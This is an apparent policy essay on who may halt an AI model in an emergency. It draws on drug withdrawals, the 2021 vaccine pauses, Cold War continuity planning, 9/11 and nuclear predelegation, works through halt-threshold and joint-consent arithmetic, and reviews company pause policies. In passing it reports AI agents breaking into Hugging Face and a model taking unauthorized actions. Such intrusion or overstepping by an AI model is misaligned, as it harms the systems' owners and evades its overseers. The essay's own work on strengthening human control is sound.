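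Relying on persuasion also leads to missed halts. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that companies or regulators withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 per cent came off the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47 per cent took more than two years. The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal did not shorten over six decades, even though reports of deaths began arriving sooner after a drug's launch.

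The evidence behind these decisions was thin. In 83 per cent of cases it consisted of case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one or a few patients. Only eight withdrawals rested on randomised comparisons. However, the study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, not those that caused a similar scare and turned out to be safe, so some of the delays may have been sensible caution at the time.

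### How the AstraZeneca suspensions spread

European law lets one country act before the others have made up their minds. Under European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a member state can suspend a medicine on its own territory if public health urgently requires it. It must give the other states its reasons by the next working day. A committee of safety experts then has 60 days to make a recommendation and a second body has 30 days to consider it, though both can agree to go faster. The European Commission can impose temporary measures at any stage for some products. (Medicines that the Union authorises centrally, such as the AstraZeneca vaccine, have a similar procedure of their own.)

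The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* describes two features of the procedure that would suit AI. A company cannot start the procedure, but if it tells regulators that it has stopped selling a drug for safety reasons, the procedure starts automatically. A developer's voluntary pause could likewise trigger an official review. The agency also checks whether related medicines have the same problem. An AI authority would similarly want to check whether a jailbreak found in one model works on others.

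Companies sometimes move to withdraw a drug before regulators finish reviewing it. When the safety committee first used its new powers to recommend suspending a treatment for abnormal blood fats, Merck moved to drop the drug before the next committee had given its opinion, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck moves to drop drug*.

In March 2021 several countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency opened an investigation on 11 March, and 17 member states had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, as *Information and vaccine hesitancy* records. The agency had about 30 reports of clots among about five million people. It concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days.

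The number of suspensions is weak evidence of danger, because the countries were not judging independently. Spain's health minister presented its suspension partly as joining other countries that had already acted. The seventeenth suspension is therefore much weaker evidence than the first. Ministers also had a reason to follow their neighbours, since one who kept using the vaccine would have taken the blame for any later death. If one government halts an AI model, others will probably feel the same pressure, and they should ask what it has found before they count its halt as evidence.

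Still, the countries that worried were partly right. The agency had noted that vaccinated people had no more clots than the general population, but that comparison combined common clots with a very rare and dangerous kind that occurred alongside low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. From early April, 12 of the 28 countries in one study stopped giving the vaccine to younger people. Denmark and Norway never resumed. An AI authority could make the same mistake if a normal total of security alerts reassured it when a few of them were of a kind nobody had seen before.

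### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

American officials acted on even fewer reports. On 13 April 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended pausing a similar vaccine because six women had developed this rare kind of clot. More than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so there was less than one reported case per million. The statement was a recommendation, not an order, from officials at the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

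The pause was partly meant to warn doctors not to treat these patients with heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could be dangerous for them. It also prompted people to look for cases they might have missed. When the pause ended on 23 April, the FDA had 15 confirmed cases, all in women aged 18 to 59. The apparent risk had more than doubled, but the agencies were more comfortable with the vaccine than ten days earlier because they knew more about who was at risk and when symptoms appeared, and doctors knew to avoid heparin.

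The vaccine came back with revised fact sheets. Johnson & Johnson had already negotiated the wording of a warning with the FDA, according to Law360. In May 2022, after further cases, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one. The 2021 restart could still have been right, because other vaccines were much harder to get then and doing without this one would have caused more harm.

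Critics of both pauses feared that they would scare people away from vaccination altogether. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not, before and after March 2021. First doses of any COVID-19 vaccine were about half a per cent lower in the countries that paused, and completed courses about 1.5 per cent lower. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries had also read about the clots, so the comparison may miss any drop in uptake that the pauses caused in both groups.

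People did turn against the suspended vaccine itself. Jain and Lorgelly cite a mid-March YouGov poll in which more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought it unsafe than safe. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes an Italian study in which the suspension moved people towards Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where more people had searched online for side effects.

The American evidence is also mixed. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed about 56,000 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Some of this rise probably happened because willing people got vaccinated and left the group. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy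 had been falling before the pause and began to rise during it.

On balance, a pause of about a week, with a public explanation, seems to do little lasting damage to trust. Both studies measured uptake or attitudes, and neither counted the people who caught COVID-19 while waiting for a dose. Those infections were probably the greater harm from the pauses, especially where no other vaccine was available.

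### When a halt is worth its cost

These decisions all weigh a possible danger against the certain cost of stopping. The comparison can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a day's halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of halting for a day. An authority should keep a model stopped as long as

*p* × *H* > *C*

The users and the company bear the cost *C* of a halt whether or not the danger is real, but the halt prevents the harm *H* only if it is. The lowest probability of danger that justifies a halt is therefore *C*/*H*. If a halt costs $50 million a day and would prevent $5 billion of harm a day if the danger is real, the threshold is 1 per cent. At a probability of 3 per cent, halting prevents an expected $150 million of harm a day, which is more than it costs. At half a per cent, it prevents an expected $25 million a day, which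 is less than it costs.

*H* includes only harm that the halt would prevent. If 60 per cent of the harm would come from copies that the authority can't reach, *H* falls to $2 billion and the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent. If another company's model could do the same damage as easily, stopping this one may prevent almost no harm. Anthropic made roughly this argument in June, when it found that other public models could identify the same flaws.

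The same arithmetic can help officials choose between a full halt and a milder measure. Suppose that cutting off a model's agents would cost $5 million a day and prevent $2.5 billion of harm, half the total. That is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.2 per cent. Stopping the model entirely would prevent the other $2.5 billion for another $45 million, which is worthwhile only above 1.8 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, a full halt would be better than doing nothing, but cutting off only the agents would be better still.

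A short halt is often worth more than this calculation suggests, because it also lets investigators find out whether the danger is real. Suppose they could settle the matter in two days, but only with the model stopped, since agents still running might destroy the evidence. Suppose also that a real attack would otherwise continue for twelve days before it became obvious. A two-day halt would cost $100 million and could prevent $60 billion of harm, so it would be worth ordering if the probability of a real attack were at least about 0.17 per cent, one sixth of the original threshold.

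This extra value lasts only while investigators are learning something they could not learn with the model running. If they can do the work just as well from stored logs, the threshold stays at 1 per cent. The threshold also returns to 1 per cent once they have nothing left to check, even if the question is still open. Tysabri's makers needed months to re-examine thousands of patients, but in an AI incident the most useful evidence may come in the first day or two, from the logs and from engineers asking what each job was for. Officials should therefore recalculate *p* every day and end the halt if it is below the threshold.

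### Why people would disagree about the numbers

The rule is simple, but people disagree about which values to use for AI. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten on the harm and a factor of four or five on the cost, which would greatly change the threshold.

| Cost of a day's halt | Harm of $500 million a day | Harm of $5 billion a day | Harm of $50 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
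| $50 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $200 million | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |

Drug regulators can at least estimate *p* and *H* by counting cases and doses. Six cases in 6.8 million doses is a rate, however uncertain. An AI authority may face the first event of its kind, with no record of how often similar signs have turned out to be harmless. One expert might honestly put the probability at 5 per cent and another at one in 10,000, and the crisis could end before anyone knows which estimate was closer.

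The harm is even harder to estimate. Somebody can always describe a worse catastrophe, and a large enough *H* would justify a halt on almost any suspicion. If officials accept a figure of $5 trillion a day, they should halt at one chance in 100,000. Refusing to consider such outcomes would be just as arbitrary, since the power exists largely to prevent them. An authority could ask whoever proposes a figure to describe the steps from the available evidence to that harm, and lower the probability for each step that nobody has seen a model complete.

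The cost of a shutdown depends on more than the company's lost revenue. Customers who can switch to another model lose little, and the company's rivals gain most of what it loses. But a hospital that has built its records around one model, or a security team using it to fight off an attack, may lose far more than it pays for the service. A company will tend to overestimate the cost and underestimate the harm from its model, while an agency that expects blame for a disaster will tend to do the opposite.

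Officials could reduce these disputes by agreeing beforehand on the cost of halting each major model, since that figure does not depend on the emergency. They would then only need to debate the probability and size of the harm. They may not have to agree even on those if every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold for a halt. The secretary, for example, could suspend phenformin without knowing whether it killed four people a month or 60. If the estimates fall on both sides, a short halt to gather evidence is usually the best choice.

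### How much proof the law should require

Statutes do not usually state how probable a harm must be before officials can act. eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* defines an imminent hazard as requiring enough evidence to show a significant threat that should be corrected immediately, without waiting for a hearing. Officials can find a hazard at any point in the chain of events leading to harm, even if the final injury has not happened. They must also consider how many injuries to expect and how severe they would be, so a larger harm can justify acting on a smaller probability.

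The SAFE AI Act's phrase, "serious and immediate danger", sounds similar but may be narrower. In the phenformin case, "imminent" meant that harm was likely before the ordinary proceedings ended, which could be a year away, but a judge might read "immediate" as within hours. The AI Kill Switch Act is the strictest of the three about timing, because its emergency power requires an incident that "has occurred". Officials would then have firm evidence that something happened, but not necessarily that anything worse will follow, since a model may have concealed something trivial once and be no danger to anyone.

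In the invented hospital case, the supplier's staff trace the intrusion to the model on Thursday evening, three and a half days before the attackers can lock the hospitals' suppliers out. Under the imminent hazard standard, officials could act that evening, because no hearing would finish by Monday. Under a "serious and immediate danger" standard, the company's lawyers could argue that a danger due on Monday is not immediate on Thursday. A law that requires an incident before officials can act could make them wait even longer.

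Even "substantial likelihood" could be too strict, because few people would call 1 per cent substantial. A rule requiring officials to think the danger more likely than not would be much worse. With the figures used above, an official who was 49 per cent sure would have to let the model run, at an expected cost of about $2.4 billion a day. A law could avoid this by letting officials act when the risk is unreasonable given the size of the harm and the cost of stopping, and by listing those considerations as the phenformin order did. It could also vary the burden of proof with time. To stop the model for the first two days, officials would need only a plausible account of how the harm could happen. To keep it stopped longer, they would have to show what they had learned.

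## Who may order a halt when officials are absent or disagree

A law with a sensible standard of proof can still fail if nobody with the power to apply it can be reached. In the invented hospital case, 60 hours passed while two agencies argued and the official who could settle the matter was travelling. Governments have planned for missing officials since the early Cold War, when they feared losing an entire capital at once, and a halt authority could borrow much of that planning.

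### What continuity planners settle in advance

FEMA, the US disaster agency, sets the rules for the whole executive branch in its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024). Each department first lists its essential functions, the work it cannot put off even in a disaster, and makes one senior official accountable for each. It then identifies the people, records, equipment and buildings each function needs. The rest of the plan protects only what is on the list. A department could easily leave off the power to halt AI models, since it might not use that power for years.

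The next step is to write an order of succession, which lists who takes over an office when its holder is absent. FEMA requires at least three successors, listed by job title so the list stays correct when people change jobs. For the heads of large departments, at least one successor should work far from the others where possible. If a post needs the Senate's approval, the list must also follow the Vacancies Reform Act, which limits who can fill in and for how long.

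Delegation lets a subordinate use the holder's power for a particular purpose while the holder remains in office, so it suits brief absences, such as a flight. The written delegation has to state when it takes effect, when it ends, what its limits are and whether the subordinate can pass the power on. Some delegations name a specific person because the task requires training, as with awarding contracts. Halting a model is probably such a task, since the deputy may have to judge a security alert overnight.

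Departments also plan for losing their headquarters. Staff can move to an alternate site, near enough to reach but far enough away to escape the same flood or blackout. The department can also transfer its functions to people who already work in another region, which is called devolution. Either arrangement must be running within 12 hours of activation and able to continue for at least 30 days. An older federal circular, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set the same 12-hour target but a duration of only "up to 30 days".

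Twelve hours is about 7 per cent of a week-long crisis, which is tolerable. But the 12 hours start only when somebody activates the plan, and in the hospital case nobody would have had an obvious reason to activate it, because the building was standing and the official was alive. Succession covers an official who is "otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers could argue for some time about whether a long flight qualifies. A halt authority needs a more mechanical rule, such as letting the next person act if the official has not answered within an hour on two separate channels.

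FEMA asks departments to plan four communication channels in a fixed order, for example the ordinary telephone network, mobile phones, satellite phones and radio. It warns that recipients rarely monitor the third channel unless both sides have arranged it beforehand.

### The afternoon of 30 March 1981

When a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel at about 2:30 p.m., the president's staff had a chain of command but had trouble agreeing on what it meant. Reagan was soon in surgery, and Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas in a plane with no secure voice link. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped the discussions in the White House Situation Room, and the Hoover Institution (2001) published his account with extracts from the tapes.

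At about 3:30, a presidential aide called from the hospital to confirm that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had command of the armed forces until Bush returned. Weinberger did not yet know whether the gunman had acted alone, and a Soviet submarine was slightly closer to the coast than usual. He had bomber crews move from their quarters to their planes, which would save about four minutes if they had to take off.

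Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, did not know this when he went upstairs to the press room. He told reporters that no alert measures were necessary or contemplated, and that he was "in control here". He also put himself directly after the vice president in the constitutional order, although the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate come before the secretary of state. When he returned, he and Weinberger argued about whether moving the crews counted as an alert.

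People in the room were talking about two different kinds of authority, which was part of the trouble. In the rough transcript in the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)*, one speaker tells Weinberger that he has "the command authority" but that Haig has "the succession authority". Another asks what the Constitution says "when the right man is not available to make a decision". They also had poor information. The press secretary, James Brady, survived, but they heard that he had died and stopped for a moment of silent prayer before learning that nobody had confirmed it.

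Bush reached the White House at about 7 p.m., four and a half hours after the shooting. The confusion caused no harm, and Allen thought the group had worked well together despite some flare-ups. Haig later told CBS News that his statement had reassured the rest of the world. In an AI crisis, a developer might not know whom to follow if an acting secretary said nothing was wrong while a deputy with delegated power ordered a halt. The government should tell developers beforehand which office's signature makes a halt order valid.

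### The shoot-down order on 11 September 2001

According to the 9/11 Commission, officials understood before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that only the president and the secretary of defence could order the military to shoot down an airliner. Both were hard to reach that morning. President George W. Bush was at a school in Florida and then in the air. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was helping with the rescue effort outside the Pentagon and did not reach its command centre until shortly before 10:30. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was abroad, and the general in charge of North American air defence was on his way to his operations centre.

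Vice President Dick Cheney gave the order from a shelter under the White House. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* (2004) and its final report give the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93, the last hijacked plane, crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10 | Fighter pilots over Washington hear that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney hears that a plane is 80 miles away and authorises fighters to engage it |
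| 10:18 | Cheney calls the president, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the regional air defence centre controlling the fighters |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order, which is wrong |
| 10:42 | Other fighters begin taking off with permission to shoot at the lead pilot's discretion |

Cheney decided almost at once. He said the president had already approved the idea in an earlier call, and the president remembered this too. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of that call, although the records were incomplete. An aide suggested the 10:18 call to make sure the president knew about the decision.

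The order then took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the air defence centre in New York State, where officers did not pass it on because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' only instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Meanwhile, a Secret Service agent was relaying instructions by phone to an Air National Guard general near Washington, who told his pilots that they could decide for themselves when to shoot. According to the 9/11 Commission, the president and vice president did not know that these fighters had taken off, and there is no evidence that air defence headquarters knew either.

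Several agencies had also set up separate conference calls, which one witness described to the 9/11 Commission as "competing venues for command and control". The aviation authority did not join the Pentagon's call until 10:17, partly because operators had trouble finding secure phone numbers. The person who joined had no responsibility for hijackings.

A faster chain of command would still have carried some risk. At about 10:30, officials in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter. The pilots might well have recognised it in time.

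In an AI halt, an engineer is in the same position as those officers if told to "stop the model" without knowing whether that includes test copies or customers in hospitals. An order written in advance can answer those questions. It should also come through one channel and carry a number the engineer can check against a list, so that nobody acts on instructions passed on by someone who heard them over the phone.

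### Eisenhower's advance permission

Nuclear planners have faced a much more dangerous version of the problem of absent leaders. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate leader gives the order, even after a surprise attack, and never otherwise. Giving more people the power to launch makes it more likely that weapons will launch when they should, but also that they will launch when they shouldn't. Adding locks and approvals makes both less likely.

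Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons rests with the head of state alone. An enemy could therefore try to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off one person. In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower addressed this risk by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed.

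Commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking higher authority only after a major attack on the United States or on large American forces, and only if they had no time or means to ask. The permission ended as soon as they could communicate with the president or whoever was acting for the president. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces part of the instructions to the bomber command. For a nuclear attack on the United States, the instructions required both proof, through approved procedures, that the attack had happened and a complete loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs.

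Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself and tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the power "through accident or misinformation". He also had a senior defence official meet the commanders to check that they all understood the instructions the same way. The files suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

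If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone. Arceneaux argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make the crisis more dangerous.

The power to halt an AI model can be delegated much more freely than the power to launch a nuclear strike, because officials can reverse a wrongful halt but not a strike. A Carnegie Endowment chapter comparing nuclear weapons with cyber defence suggests that defenders against cyberattacks may also need some authority in advance to act quickly enough. Eisenhower's conditions would suit AI halts well. A deputy could halt a model after verifying the incident and failing to reach the Secretary, and would lose that power once the Secretary was back in contact.

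Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and scholars apparently did not mention them in print until the 1980s. That secrecy would not work for AI shutdowns, because a developer that gets an order from an unfamiliar deputy on a Saturday night has to be able to check that the deputy has the authority to give it. The list of titles should therefore be public, though the phone numbers need not be.

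### Two boards and a weekend

Delegation deals with absence by letting fewer people decide, but banking law shows that several people can also decide quickly if they have prepared. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, but about 88 per cent of this bank's deposits were uninsured. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, which would probably have meant losses for those depositors. Officials feared that customers of other banks would then rush to withdraw their money, and some already were.

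The "systemic risk exception" allows the FDIC to protect every depositor. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must first recommend using it in writing, with at least two thirds of each board in favour. The Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, reconstructs how officials completed these steps in roughly two days.

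Staff at the two agencies collected and compared figures on bank withdrawals over the weekend. FDIC lawyers sent their draft to the Treasury and other regulators before the board met, and revised it in response to their comments. Treasury staff meanwhile briefed the secretary and talked to investors. Both boards voted unanimously. On Sunday 12 March, the secretary met the president and approved the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which New York had closed that day.

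Congress had created the exception in 1991, so the regulators didn't have to find a legal basis over the weekend. They also had examiners who already knew the banks and could call them. Under the two-thirds rule, one absent or dissenting board member could not have blocked the decision. The most urgent step, closing the bank, required action only by California, and the bank had already stopped operating when the larger group was deciding what to do with it.

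Because everyone agreed, the case offers little evidence about what happens when officials are divided. It is also hard to tell whether they were right. Conditions seemed to stabilise by the end of March, but GAO says it is unclear what would have happened without the exception. By law, the Treasury secretary must document the decision and banks must repay any loss to the FDIC (Congressional Research Service, 2026). GAO must then review every use. This kind of audit would suit AI halts because it makes officials more careful without taking any time during the emergency.

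### The arithmetic of joint consent

We can calculate how many wrongful halts each extra required signature prevents and how many needed halts it blocks. Suppose four offices share the power to halt a model. When a halt is needed, each has a 0.9 probability of answering in time and agreeing. When a halt is not needed, each has a 0.05 probability of wrongly agreeing. Suppose for now that the offices are independent, so one office's absence or mistake does not change the probabilities for the others.

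The probability that all four agree to a needed halt is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. For a rule requiring any three, we add the probability that exactly three agree. There are four ways to choose the missing office, so the total is

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.6561 + 0.2916 = 0.9477

The same method gives the other figures.

| Consents required | Needed halt goes ahead | Unneeded halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
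| All four | 66% | 0.0006% |
| Any three | 95% | 0.05% |
| Any two | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 18.5% |

Requiring all four offices to agree looks like a poor choice. It would block about a third of needed halts, and requiring only three would raise the rate of wrongful halts to just one in about 2,000 false alarms. The choice between one, two and three is harder. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, five of them real, letting any one office order a halt would cause about 18 wrongful halts and almost certainly miss no real emergencies. Requiring two would cut the wrongful halts to about one, and would miss a real emergency only about once in 50 such batches.

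Deputies help under every rule, but they help most when the rule is strict. If each office has one deputy who can sign, and the official and the deputy are each available 90 per cent of the time, someone in that office can sign 99 per cent of the time. All four offices would then agree to a needed halt 96 per cent of the time. With three successors per office, which is FEMA's minimum, the figure rises to 99.96 per cent. Legislators can therefore require many signatures if they also require deputies.

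### When offices fail together

These figures are too optimistic because a crisis tends to affect all the offices at once. A cyberattack could disable their shared phone network. All four officials might be at the same summit, or might have left office on the same day in January. Their deputies are likely to be away on the same public holiday.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something cuts off all four offices together, and that each is still available 90 per cent of the time overall. The any-one rule now fails about once in 20 emergencies instead of once in 10,000. Requiring all four works 77 per cent of the time, which is better than before, because the absences now tend to coincide. More deputies in the same building would do little about the shared failure, but a deputy in another city with a satellite phone would help much more. This is why continuity planners care so much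 about distance.

Offices also make mistakes together. Suppose that a misleading intelligence report convinces all four offices in 4 per cent of false alarms, and that each office still wrongly agrees 5 per cent of the time overall. The unanimous rule then produces a wrongful halt in 4 per cent of false alarms, over 6,000 times the figure in the table. That is only about half the rate if any one office could order a halt, which is about 8 per cent. The European governments that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after seeing their neighbours do so were likewise judging only partly independently.

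This makes the Silicon Valley Bank weekend look slightly less reassuring. Sharing the analysis helped the two boards decide quickly, but a mistake in it could have misled both. An AI authority could keep some independence by having one office search the developer's own logs for an innocent explanation while the others read the intelligence.

Counting only consents treats an office that refuses the same as one that hasn't replied, even though a refusal from an office that has read the evidence gives the others useful information. A rule could drop silent offices from the count after two hours and require a majority of those that answered, with at least two in favour. This would stop an official from blocking a halt simply by not returning calls.

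### The four offices in the AI Kill Switch Act

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want AI kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer about who decides, at least when officials are available. Of the four offices in the U.S. House of Representatives text, only the Secretary of Homeland Security has to consent. The order goes out through the CISA director, and the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence only give advice.

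If each office again has a 0.9 chance of being available, a rule that needs only the Secretary works 90 per cent of the time. If the CISA director must also be available to issue the order, the figure falls to 81 per cent. If consultation means speaking to the other two officials, all four must be available, and the figure falls to 66 per cent. The bill does not define consultation, and a company fighting an order would ask whether a voicemail to the Director of National Intelligence was enough. A clause letting the Secretary act first and consult later, if either official has not answered within two hours, would remove the problem.

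Consultation is still useful because the intelligence director may know who is behind an attack, and the Commerce Department may know which businesses would stop working without the model. The Secretary can overrule their objections, which settles a disagreement quickly if the Secretary wants to act. But if the other three are alarmed and the Secretary is unconvinced, the bill gives them no way to order a halt.

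Absence is easier to fix, perhaps without changing the bill. The bill would become part of the Homeland Security Act, which generally lets the Secretary delegate functions to other officials in the department. A Secretary could sign a standing delegation to the CISA director on taking office, with conditions like Eisenhower's. A company might argue that Congress wanted the Secretary to decide personally, because the bill mentions the two officials separately. Adding a sentence to the bill that allows the delegation would prevent that argument, and another could name who acts if the CISA post is also vacant.

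### One signature for a day, three for longer

The number of offices that must approve a halt could depend on how long it lasts. Any one of the four offices could order a 24-hour pause, and extending it would require three. Every office that meets the federal continuity standard should have a working substitute within the first 12 hours, which leaves another 12 hours for people to read the evidence and argue.

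This arrangement makes false alarms less costly. At the earlier figure of $50 million for each day's halt, a false alarm would cost an average of $167 million if any one office could order an eighteen-day halt, the length of Fable's. If one office can order only the first 24 hours and the other seventeen days need three signatures, the average is just under $10 million. That assumes the offices make mistakes independently. If a misleading report can convince all four, as in the example above, the average rises to about $38 million, nearly all of it from the longer halt. The offices should therefore have to consider new evidence before extending a pause, even if it is only the first day's findings from the logs.

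In a real emergency, one office could almost always start the pause, but three offices would agree to continue it only 95 per cent of the time. With one deputy for each office, that rises to 99.9 per cent. Alternatively, the model could stay stopped until somebody decides otherwise. This is safer if the model is dangerous, but officials' absence would prolong the halt even if the model is harmless.

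In the hospital case, either agency could have ordered the pause on Thursday evening without waiting for the travelling official. Even if ordering and carrying out the pause had still taken 31 hours, every copy would have stopped by 04:00 on Saturday, more than two days before the attackers were ready. But a 24-hour pause that began when the order was signed would have expired on Friday night, before the cloud company stopped the second copy. The 24 hours should start only when someone has confirmed that the last known copy is off.

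Letting one office act alone also makes misuse easier. An official with a grudge against a company could repeatedly shut down its main product for a day at a time. The law could bar a second pause on the same evidence and send every order issued by one office alone to an auditor. Two offices might also give opposite instructions, as Weinberger and Haig in effect did in 1981. The simplest rule is for the developer to obey the order to stop, since wrongly pausing for a day usually does less harm than wrongly continuing.

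The opposite worry is that nobody will use the power. An official who halts a popular model alone will get all the blame if the alarm is false, so each of the four may wait for another to go first. Some officials probably like needing a second signature because it spreads the blame. A weekly rota would help. The office on duty would have to either order the pause or explain in writing, within an hour, why it did not.

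## Authority to stop a model inside the company that runs it

The developer can usually stop a model before a government can, no matter which officials must sign the government's order. Suppose that in the invented hospital case, the supplier's staff had phoned someone at the developer on Thursday night who could stop the developer's own servers without asking permission. Much of the attack might have ended then, although the cloud company's copy of the model would have kept running. This only works if someone awake at the developer has the power to stop the model, knows they have it, and expects to keep their job after using it.

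### What the companies have published

The best-known check at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When the committee became independent, OpenAI gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. AllMind reports that regulators in California and Delaware made this power a condition of their agreements with OpenAI over its new business structure, so the company could not easily remove it. But the power concerns releases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test.

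For all other decisions, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final say to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, makes recommendations. The leadership can act without waiting for the group's recommendation, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". In an emergency, the leadership can therefore stop a model without convening a committee, but it can also keep a model running while the group is still reading the evidence. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions afterwards.

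OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, adopted after the July intrusion, at least gives staff a procedure to follow at night. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls the pause automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to staff on the safety, security and research teams. The rule does not specify whose view prevails if the researchers are sure an alarm is false and the security staff are not.

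OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers to response teams that contain incidents under an internal plan. The framework does not name an officer, though the plan may well do so. Duties assigned to a team also depend on the team continuing to exist. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the intrusion. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

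Anthropic's former pause commitment, which it dropped in February 2026, was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment dated from the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and covered both development and deployment. It required a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

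Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, which is weaker than a promise to pause.

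For a crisis lasting days, the change probably matters less than the critics feared. The old commitment covered capabilities that exceeded safeguards, which a company would normally discover in planned tests, not a model that was already attacking somebody. The argument about rivals is also much weaker over a few days, because a competitor that could gain a lot from Anthropic's absence for a year would gain very little in a weekend.

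Anthropic has paused training since then. Nolan reports that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that staff Anthropic moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first.

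The company's leaders made that decision while planning work that had not started, so it is weak evidence about who could stop an active run overnight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, to make room for an international deal. Their disagreement is about development over years, and they could easily agree about an emergency stop.

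Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a listed danger level can be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The same applies to high-risk uses inside the company. The framework does not identify that function, and its governance section is a single short paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the section "thin". Given the scale of its services, Google almost certainly has engineers on call at all hours, but an outsider with urgent news could not learn from the framework whom to call.

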